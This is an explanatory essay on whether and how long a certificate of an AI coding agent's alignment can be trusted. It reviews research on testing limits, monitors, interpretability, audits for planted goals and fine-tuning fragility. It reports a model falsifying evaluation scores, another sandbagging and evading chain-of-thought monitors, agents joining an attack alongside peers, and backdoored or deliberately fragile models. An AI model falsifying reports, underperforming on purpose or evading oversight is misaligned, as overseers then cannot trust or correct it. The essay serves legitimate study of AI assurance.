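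If an agent passes both tests, its ratings are within δ of the human's in every state. Even if these errors all push in the same direction, the total loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which equals ε. This bound holds for any available actions and any connections between states, so the result extends to infinitely many environments. The same test gives a looser guarantee where later rewards count for more.

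Each query requires a lot of testing because it returns the agent's choice in every state. With a million states, the two queries return about two million answers. The tester must also know the human's rating of every state, describe the states the same way the agent does, and be able to build any environment. For the coding agent, these would include one where a gamble really could leak the payroll file.

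Brown and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Agarwal mainly because they assume the agent is rational. All of a rational agent's behaviour follows from a single reward function, so it can't change in one untested situation and stay the same everywhere else. The agent also can't have one set of values for tests and another for work, because the reward depends only on the shared states. The two theorems are compatible, since they concern different kinds of agents.

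The rationality assumption also needs a small correction. Brown and colleagues point out that an agent that values every state equally counts as rational whatever it does. Such an agent could, by luck, make all the right choices in both test environments and then do anything outside them. The proof doesn't cover this case because it divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero here.

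Language models don't obviously fit the assumption. Angell and colleagues found that just rewording a question can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. It is hard to see what fixed reward function over states that humans would recognise could produce that.

Brown and colleagues also tried approximate tests in a driving simulator, where the tester learned the human's values by asking them to choose between pairs of routes. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

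### Agents that rewrite themselves

A proof about one version of an agent may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita considers programs that modify themselves and asks whether an algorithm can predict if a modification will preserve safety. Let Φ be the rule that turns program x into its successor Φ(x). The theorem, in a preprint, is that under certain conditions no algorithm can decide membership of the set

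{x : x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe}.

The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time. If the effect of a modification depends only on what a program computes, then whether the program keeps its safety status when modified also depends only on what it computes. Some programs have this property and others don't, so no algorithm can decide it for all of them.

One condition treats a program that never produces output as unsafe, which is odd for a theorem about safety. The condition isn't essential, because the proof needs only a rule that preserves the status of some programs and changes that of others.

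A more serious problem is that Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program will be safe after a modification, even if it is known to be safe now. This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which also covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and a checker can predict this without examining the program. The weaker claim that no general method can predict the outcome of some other modifications is still true.

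Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. They could then try to prove that each permitted change preserves safety. The coding agent's certificate avoids the problem more simply, because it lapses at the first material change and so does not cover the agent's successors.

The paper also argues that adding supervisors doesn't help. A supervisor that could check a general AI would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and the top one would always be uncertified. The proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself too. A company could instead use a checker that never changes and require the agent to supply a proof with each action, since checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and objects that the agent couldn't take safe actions whose proofs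 were too complex.

### The wider claims

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and argues that safe machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for acting well in the world. Yao argues that to teach a model those rules, they would need a comprehensive set of examples, which they could produce only if they already had the list.

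The same argument would seem to imply that language models can't learn to write fluent English, since people can't list every rule of English usage either. Yet models learned to do so from an incomplete set of examples. The argument does support a much weaker conclusion, that examples alone can't guarantee correct behaviour in every case.

Yao adds five mathematical claims. One is that safe policies have zero volume among all possible policies, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This is a problem only if the search is random. For example, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half, but one half is easy to choose deliberately.

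Yao's claim that bears most directly on certification is that checking safety is coNP-complete. This resembles the result of Katz and colleagues, except that the problem is to decide whether no bad input exists. Yao's result depends on two of the stated assumptions: that the system is flexible enough to show any pattern of behaviour on a large set of inputs, and that "safe" means no catastrophic output for any input. An issuer who promises only a low failure rate on a known distribution of tasks can estimate that rate by sampling, even if ruling out every possible failure would be hard.

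Another assumption is that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as AI grows more capable. It would reach zero only if capability were unlimited, so a company could still name an error rate it would accept for any particular agent. For the most dangerous acts, though, that rate might be far too low to test.

The other three claims are that disasters are too rare to supply enough training data, that the rules of safety are too long for any network to store, and that training for capability generally works against safety. None of them shows that a cautious agent is impossible. "Ask an engineer before deleting anything" is a short rule that covers many situations, and a developer can teach it without a real disaster. Whether training for capability reduces safety is an empirical question, and in Petrova and Burden's tests the more capable models scored better on alignment.

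Yao's paper is a preprint, and in June 2025 its main theorems were still being checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Großmann treats the coNP result, like Agarwal's, as a worst-case limit.

Großmann's November 2026 preprint, which calls alignment neither solvable nor sufficient, makes a philosophical argument from other people's proofs. By "solvable" he means that alignment could be settled once and for all, across open-ended conditions of use. He has a good case on that definition, and he extends it to monitoring. He cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can always decide whether a sufficiently general system's next action will cause harm. He also cites Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Like Rice's theorem, these results rule out a method that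 works for every system, but a company can still block its coding agent's access to the payroll file.

His argument that alignment is insufficient doesn't depend on a theorem about computation. It depends on the premise that individually aligned agents can still act badly as a group. He quotes an agent from the Hugging Face incident that recognised the attack as out of bounds and carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it." A proof about that agent working alone might not have covered a situation in which hundreds of others were already breaking the rules.

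## Can evidence from inside the model support a stronger certificate?

An engineer can prove that the design of a circuit for dividing one 64-bit number by another gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, without testing each pair. There are about 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, so a million copies of the circuit, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need roughly ten quadrillion years to test them all.

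The proof starts from an exact statement of what "right" means. For a dividend a and a divisor b greater than zero, the quotient q and remainder r must satisfy

a = qb + r, with 0 ≤ r < b.

A simple dividing circuit works like long division on paper, one binary digit at a time. Suppose the remainder so far is less than b. The circuit doubles the remainder and adds the next digit of a, giving a number less than 2b. If that number is at least b, the circuit subtracts b and writes 1 in the quotient. Otherwise it writes 0. Either way, the new remainder is less than b and the equation holds for the digits processed so far. An argument about one step therefore covers all 64 steps and every pair of inputs.

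In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip led to a recall that cost the company about $475 million. Intel then turned to proofs of this kind, known as formal verification.

To treat an AI agent the same way, an issuer would need an exact specification, a structure simple enough to reason about, and a faithful model of whatever the agent acts on. A proof about the circuit hardly requires such a model, because the right answer depends only on two numbers. The coding agent's standard concerns files, programs and what engineers come to believe, so the model would have to cover all of these. The agent's network also has billions of weights that no engineer designed to do a known job, and sound proofs about networks have so far covered only small networks or limited sets of inputs.

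### Guarantees about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose supplying what is missing with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of a violation, and outsiders can check the result. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

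For the coding agent, the specification might be that no file outside the named folders changes. The world model would describe the company's file system, and the verifier would check each command before it ran.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. This is a strong objection to proving things about weights, but a verifier that checks commands doesn't have to examine the weights. His other objection, which does apply to such a verifier, is that using a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the world model matches reality.

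*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but they had no guarantee that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson expects formal verification to fall short in the same way for the AI threats that worry people most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, could require simulating years of activity in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

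*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler, trusted system when they diverge. The guarantee could cover a short period, after which the system would shut down unless the verifier approved it again.

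This works well for some of the coding agent's standard. The world model could assume that any program the agent runs may change every file it has permission to change. That exaggerates the danger but leaves no file out, so a proof based on it should hold in practice if the permission system works. Being cautious about what an engineer might do after reading a misleading report is much harder, because a model that allowed for every possible reaction would force the verifier to block nearly every report.

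Such a barrier leaves the model's tendencies unchanged. An issuer could certify the whole agent on the basis of the barrier, but only for the harms it stops.

### Reading concepts from internal activity

If an agent would pass every test under either of two rules, its passing doesn't change the odds of one rule relative to the other, but evidence from its internal activity might. Suppose one coding agent always leaves the payroll file alone and another does so only in tests. Their test records are identical, but if their internal activity differs, measuring it can help the certificate's issuer tell them apart.

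Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a new method of interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, h, for each word or piece of a word. The researchers measured how a small change in h would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. To read a new pattern of activity, they calculate

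lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here W is the model's table for turning final activity into a score for each word, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that this activity generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later, though they may never appear in its answer.

When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the reading, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the pattern contributed to the answer.

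They also tried the lens on a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to write subtly sabotaged code. At the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests, the lens reading contained "secretly" and "fraud", even where the output looked unremarkable. An unmodified model showed nothing similar. A certificate of alignment needs this kind of evidence because it points to a bad tendency before any bad behaviour occurs.

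In another case, nobody had planted the misbehaviour. During a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the reading as the model typed the false numbers.

A reading without such words is much less informative. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the lens imperfect and incomplete. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. The patterns it picks out make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to Anthropic. When the researchers removed the most active of these patterns, the model could still write fluently and recall facts, but it could barely do multi-step reasoning. A bad habit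 that doesn't require such reasoning might therefore never appear in the lens.

False alarms are possible too. If the coding agent maintains a program that detects fraud, "fraud" in its internal activity is no cause for concern. An issuer would need to know how often such words appear in harmless models doing similar work, which a few striking examples can't show.

### Reasoning traces and training records

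Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is much easier to read than internal activity, and it can reveal why an agent did something. If an agent writes "the engineer won't check this folder" before changing a file, the issuer has good evidence of a problem. A harmless-looking trace is reassuring only if the model would usually have revealed a bad plan in it.

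OpenAI tests for this property, which it calls monitorability. Its report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which the trace contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. Forkast reported that a measure of the model's control over its own trace rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra.

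OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and stressed that most of the evasion happened when researchers had told the model to evade. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on reasoning traces, some of this improvement could be due to less revealing traces. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

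Changes in how developers build models could make the problem worse. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reasoning traces a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. OpenAI's Astra model uses a looped design, which passes internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

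Training records can help an issuer decide how far to trust a trace. If a grader that sees the trace helps set the model's reward, training may teach the model to write traces that score well. OpenAI accidentally let graders see traces during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that the mistake had not made the traces less useful for monitoring. An outsider who saw only the finished models' answers would have had little chance of discovering the mistake.

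The records can also contain early warnings, as they did before the Hugging Face breach. But they show what training rewarded, which may not be what the model learned. The CoinRun researchers knew exactly how they had trained their agents, but that training was equally consistent with the agents learning to "get the coin" or to "go to the end".

### Searching for planted objectives

To test whether auditors can detect hidden tendencies, researchers plant one in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend, and trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

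Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, since the result is compatible with any true rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. The result also gives no false alarm rate, because the teams weren't trying to tell the model apart from harmless decoys.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included such decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in which one team had to identify which of another team's five models were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. Two of the models did badly on certain evaluations unless the input contained a "password", such as a particular spacing in the text. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

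In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three harmless models, and the only model they recommended deploying was a sandbagger. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. They then classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from coin flips.

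The auditors had a probe, a weighted sum of internal activity that researchers fit to examples of honest and deceptive statements. It correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but it also reacted to double negatives, and the first team had trained a harmless model to use them partly for that reason. The auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust and mostly disregarded them. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied on the probe.

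Further training was the most useful tool. Training on a single worked example from an evaluation was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that evaluation. Training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. An issuer could use this method to measure a dangerous capability, but would have more trouble using it to show that a model had concealed one.

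Sheshadri and colleagues automated the auditor so they could repeat the experiment many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

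| Tool the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Uses internal activity? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Records of scenarios from Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Many replies with a prescribed opening | No | 51.6% |
| Many messages written by the model in the user's place | No | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Steering internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

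The three best tools needed no access to the model's internal activity, though they required more control over its input than a chat window gives. They worked well because another model generated many varied prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. In one case, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using continuations of raw text.

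The investigator often had useful internal evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, so these results don't show that such evidence is worthless. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may narrow this gap between having evidence and interpreting it correctly. But even with the best of today's tools, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of attempts, so finding nothing would be weak grounds for a certificate.

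The benchmark also doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly reject a good model. Every model had something for the investigator to find, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Steering towards honesty often led models to confess to misalignment they didn't have, and a careless issuer could believe such a confession from a harmless agent.

### Planted goals and natural ones

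Any internal signal needs to be checked against cases where the truth is known, and researchers planted most of those cases. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of planted goals and falsely flags 5 per cent of harmless models. Suppose also that an issuer thinks one in 100 agents with a clean test record is misaligned. If natural misalignment is as easy to detect as the planted kind, a clean reading reduces that chance to about 1 in 940. If the detector catches only 20 per cent of natural cases, the chance falls only to about 1 in 120. Even at the 90 per cent rate, about 85 per cent of alarms would be false, because aligned agents are far more common in this example.

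Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a small part of a model's internal activity, whereas a tendency that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out. Their best tool also did far better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with a success rate of 86.6 per cent in one group. Asking such a model to continue raw text may recover those documents, which a naturally misaligned model would not have.

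The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about hiding their abilities. A model that had to work out when to cheat might leave more evidence in its trace, but it might also resist the further training that exposed the planted sandbaggers. An issuer therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the measured success rates up or down.

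Testing on more planted cases would help only to a point. A detector that caught all 14 kinds of behaviour in *AuditBench* could still miss up to about 19 per cent of other kinds, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n bound. The 19 per cent figure holds only if the other kinds come from the same source as the 14, which naturally occurring kinds do not.

A developer can also spoil a detector by training a model against it. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training hid behaviour from internal detectors, and they banned the technique in their game. The issuer would therefore need records showing that the developer didn't use the detector, or a closely related one, during training.

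Natural cases of misconduct, such as Claude Opus 4.6's falsified scores, would make a better check, and developers could save the internal activity from each one they find. But these would all be cases that somebody had already noticed from the model's behaviour. Internal evidence matters most for agents whose behaviour has shown no sign of a problem, and a detector that works on the saved cases may not work on those agents.

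## Why does a certificate go out of date?

Suppose the issuer has good evidence, and the coding agent meets the standard on the day the issuer signs the certificate. Four kinds of change can later make the certificate false or leave people without good reason to believe it.

| What changes | Example for the coding agent | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The model's developer retrains it, or the company gives the agent access to the payroll system | It may become false |
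| Its surroundings | Attackers start hiding instructions in the code that the agent reads | It may become false, although the agent is the same |
| The evidence | The testers discover that their grader misses half of all breaches | It may still be true, but the tests support it less well |
| The standard | The company now also requires the agent to report failed attempts | It covers only the old standard |

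Many parts of an agent can change. A developer can update the weights, an administrator can edit the instructions or add a tool, the company can widen the permissions, and the agent adds to its own memory as it works. The effect of a new permission is fairly easy to think about. For example, if the agent couldn't open the payroll file in any test, the tests didn't show what it would do with access. New weights are harder to judge, because even a small update can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it.

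### Two networks that agree until someone updates them

Two models that behave identically can respond differently to the same training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

A network with only two weights is enough to show why. It multiplies its input x by w₁, then multiplies the result by w₂:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x.

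Suppose one network has the weights (1, 1) and another has the weights (0.1, 10). Each network's weights multiply to 1, so the two networks give the same output for every input. A test that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish them.

A developer now trains both networks on one example, in which the input is 1 and the output should be 2. The error is ½(f(1) − 2)², and the training method, gradient descent, moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

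w₁ − 0.1 · (f(1) − 2) · w₂ and w₂ − 0.1 · (f(1) − 2) · w₁.

Both networks start with an output of 1, so f(1) − 2 is −1, and each weight grows by a tenth of the other. The first network's weights become (1.1, 1.1) and its output rises to 1.21, a modest move towards 2. The second network's weights become (1.1, 10.01), and its output jumps to about 11.01.

For any two weights whose product is 1, the output after this update is

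1.01 + 0.1(w₁² + w₂²).

Tests reveal the product of the weights, but the update's effect depends on the sum of their squares. Someone who wanted to deceive a tester could keep the product at 1 and choose the weights so that the output after the update is any value they like, from 1.21 upwards.

Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to large networks by rescaling two neighbouring layers so that the changes cancel out. Under mild conditions, for any set of forbidden answers and any training data, however harmless, some network passes every black-box test but gives a forbidden answer after a single update on those data. Even unlimited black-box testing of the original network therefore can't certify how it will behave after the update. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden neurons.

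This is a different problem from distribution shift, because the two networks behave differently only once somebody changes their weights.

An issuer can get around the theorem by reading the weights, since (0.1, 10) is visibly different from (1, 1), or by testing the second network after the update, when it outputs 11.01. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to consider the weights, the method of updating or the behaviour after the update.

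The researchers also made altered versions of two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. These did about as well as the originals on tests of safety, honesty and privacy. After one small update on harmless examples, the altered models answered many harmful requests, gave dishonest answers and revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten. The original models stayed stable after the same update. When the update used maths problems instead, the altered models mostly kept behaving well, so an issuer who tried only one sample update could miss the weakness.

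Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose and leave open how often ordinary training does the same. They suggest that milder fragility, such as misbehaviour after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. Their language models also weren't exact functional copies of the originals, so a wider set of tests might have distinguished the two.

The result means that the issuer can't assume the 1,000 clean runs apply to the next version of the model, even if the developer calls the update minor. It doesn't refute the coding agent's certificate, which lapses at the first material change.

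### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Developers can make a model less safe without meaning to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could make it more likely to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reproduced the effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models after fine-tuning on material such as maths problems and code.

Fine-tuning can also make more recent models worse at refusing harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026) compared 16 models from four families, fine-tuned on maths, code, general instructions, medicine or law, with the versions they started from. Fifteen of the 16 had a lower combined score on seven tests of refusing harmful requests. The effect depended on both the model and the subject, so *SafeTune* recommends measuring the safety of each version a company deploys rather than inferring it from the subject of the training.

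Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer after its medical training, while three others were less safe. An issuer who knows only that a developer has specialised a model therefore can't tell whether it will behave better or worse.

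*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why later training can weaken a model's safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or a small share of the weights, in which case later training could easily undo it. The model may also return to habits from its original training because that training used far more text. Other researchers blame the new data, for example when it closely resembles the data used in safety training.

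The effect of fine-tuning on safety may also depend partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a robust estimate of a fine-tuned model's safety requires several rounds of fine-tuning and evaluation under a range of settings. An issuer who certifies one finished model can test that model, but a single good result is not enough to approve in advance a fine-tuning procedure that the developer will use every month.

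Most of these studies measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. The coding agent's standard requires it to stay in the right folders, protect data and report truthfully, and a model could get worse at refusing without getting worse at any of these. The studies give the issuer a reason to retest after fine-tuning, but they don't predict the results.

### Changes that nobody announces

A company that rents a model over the internet may not know when it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check. The method sends the model a single letter, "x", and records the probabilities it assigns to the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory trials, it could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.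 At the prices used in the paper, hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year.

Researchers tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 were to models whose weights are public. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a model would have about a 35 per cent chance of changing at least once during the coding agent's six-month certificate, though the real figure depends heavily on the provider.

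A suspected change might be harmless. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to give details. An issuer can therefore use the method to detect possible changes, but needs other tests to determine whether a change affects alignment.

Someone can also change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

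Even announced updates can have side effects. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes research in which a new version did better on average but failed some tasks that the old one had handled. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that, after an update, models were almost twice as likely to get much worse at meeting a requirement if their instructions didn't mention it. For example, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48 per cent less likely than its May version to produce text that was easy to skim when nobody had asked for this. The company would therefore be wise to put the certificate's standard into the coding agent's instructions, because an agent that leaves security checks on without being told to may stop doing so after an update.

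*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model providers publish. All nine label their models with dates or version numbers, and seven publish safety measurements. None of them gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the safety report. Some names don't refer to a fixed model. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. A certificate that identified the coding agent's model by such a name would soon have applied to more than one model.

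### Memory and long tasks

The coding agent can also change through its own work. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to write a script that checks whether a service is running. The agent saves a note about the procedure. In a later session, the user asks for the check, and the agent follows its note and exposes login details, even though nobody attacked it or asked it to do anything wrong.

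Memory's contribution to such failures is hard to measure, because a rise in violations that looks like a change in the agent can come from its surroundings. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on messages from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated over time, but they also did so with an agent that had no memory. Enron was approaching collapse, and its emails were becoming more sensitive.

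To separate the two causes, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages, gave every copy the same test requests, and compared the results with those of an agent without memory. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, violations caused by memory usually became more common as the memory grew. These violations reached about 30 to 50 per cent of the test requests with memory systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed around 10 to 20 per cent with a system that kept mainly recent material. The researchers chose some requests because those requests had caused trouble in a pilot, so these figures don't estimate how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

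The researchers also tested agents much like the coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each agent had a saved note that led it to handle login details unsafely, and the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated work to its memory. The individual violation rates are rough because there were only 20 test tasks, but they rose with the amount of added material in all seven combinations of model and software. None of the agents pointed out the problem.

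The decline may not stop on its own. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that learned from a record of harmless tasks became easier to misuse, and none returned to its original level of safety. The decline can also be sudden. One agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) remained about as safe as before for many rounds, then became much less safe at round 60. If the issuer had checked that agent at round 50, it would have found little change, and the result would have been out of date by round 60.

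An agent can also move away from the goal in its original instructions over the course of a single task, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) measured it over more than 100,000 tokens of work. All the agents tested drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and they came under pressure to abandon their goal.

Newer models seem better at resisting such pressure. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents kept to their goal. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see what it had done, they often drifted too. So the coding agent might keep to its standard when it starts a job, but break it when it takes over another agent's half-finished job.

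*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on programming tasks in which code comments contained arguments against the agent's instructions. The agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but were reluctant to give up security or privacy. Violations tended to increase as the work went on. A comment claiming that a file in another folder contains a security hole could be more dangerous than a plain request to ignore the rules, because the agent might edit the file for what looks like a good reason and still breach its standard.

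Goal drift during a task can mislead an issuer even if the agent starts every task in the same state. If all 1,000 test tasks took ten minutes, the certificate was never based on good evidence about tasks that take all day. When the company starts assigning longer jobs, the certificate may seem to expire, but the company is using the agent outside the tested domain.

### The same product among better attackers

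A product can lose its assurance without changing. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) makes this argument about the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software or connect to networks. Most of the Act's obligations apply from December 2027.

Under the Act, a manufacturer must assess the risks and sell its product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use in practice. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the conformity assessment happens once, when the product reaches the market, and only a "substantial modification" reopens it. He gives the example of an internet-connected camera whose built-in software never changes. On the day of the assessment, nobody knows of an exploitable flaw. A year later, somebody releases an AI agent that finds one cheaply. The camera is now easy to break into, but since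 nobody has modified it, nothing triggers a new assessment.

The original statement remains true, because nobody knew of a flaw on the day of the assessment. But the buyer no longer has reason to treat it as a sign that the camera is safe, because it was a good sign only while finding flaws took scarce and expensive human skill. In the final of a United States government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted, along with 18 real ones, at about $152 per task.

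Besides the first assessment, the Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities and supply updates for a stated period. Mayoral-Vilches argues that these fixes will come too late. He cites a collection of 3,549 vulnerabilities paired with ways to exploit them, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. But the collection includes only vulnerabilities that somebody learned to exploit, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws become dangerous in the first place. He also cites contests between AI agents in which defenders patched 54 per cent of vulnerabilities and attackers gained a first foothold in 28 per cent of cases. So attackers don't automatically win, but better defenders don't help a camera that nobody defends or updates.

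Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of continuous, AI-run defence he recommends. His point about the camera doesn't depend on whether that defence works.

The argument also applies to the coding agent, although whether the agent becomes less aligned depends on how alignment is defined. Suppose the agent obeys one in ten of the instructions that attackers hide in code, and that one task in 10,000 contains such an instruction when the issuer tests it. The agent then breaks its standard for this reason in one task in 100,000, which 1,000 test tasks would almost certainly miss. If attackers later put such instructions in one task in 20, the rate rises to one in 200, or 0.5 per cent, which is above the 0.3 per cent bound supported by the tests without a violation. The agent's response to these instructions has not changed. If alignment is a disposition, the agent was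 always flawed, but on Duffey's view that alignment is a rate of violations under given conditions, it met the standard before and no longer does.

A certificate can also go out of date because the people overseeing the agent change how they work. The certificate depends on an engineer approving each change before release. After five months without an incident, the engineers may start approving changes without reading them. The rule would still be in force, but it would protect the company less than it did when the issuer examined it.

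### Better tests and new rules

New evidence can undermine a certificate even if the agent hasn't changed. If a new test shows that the same coding agent that was certified falsifies its reports when a task runs late, the certificate was false from the start. The issuer may still have acted reasonably, since the best tests at the time didn't detect this behavior.

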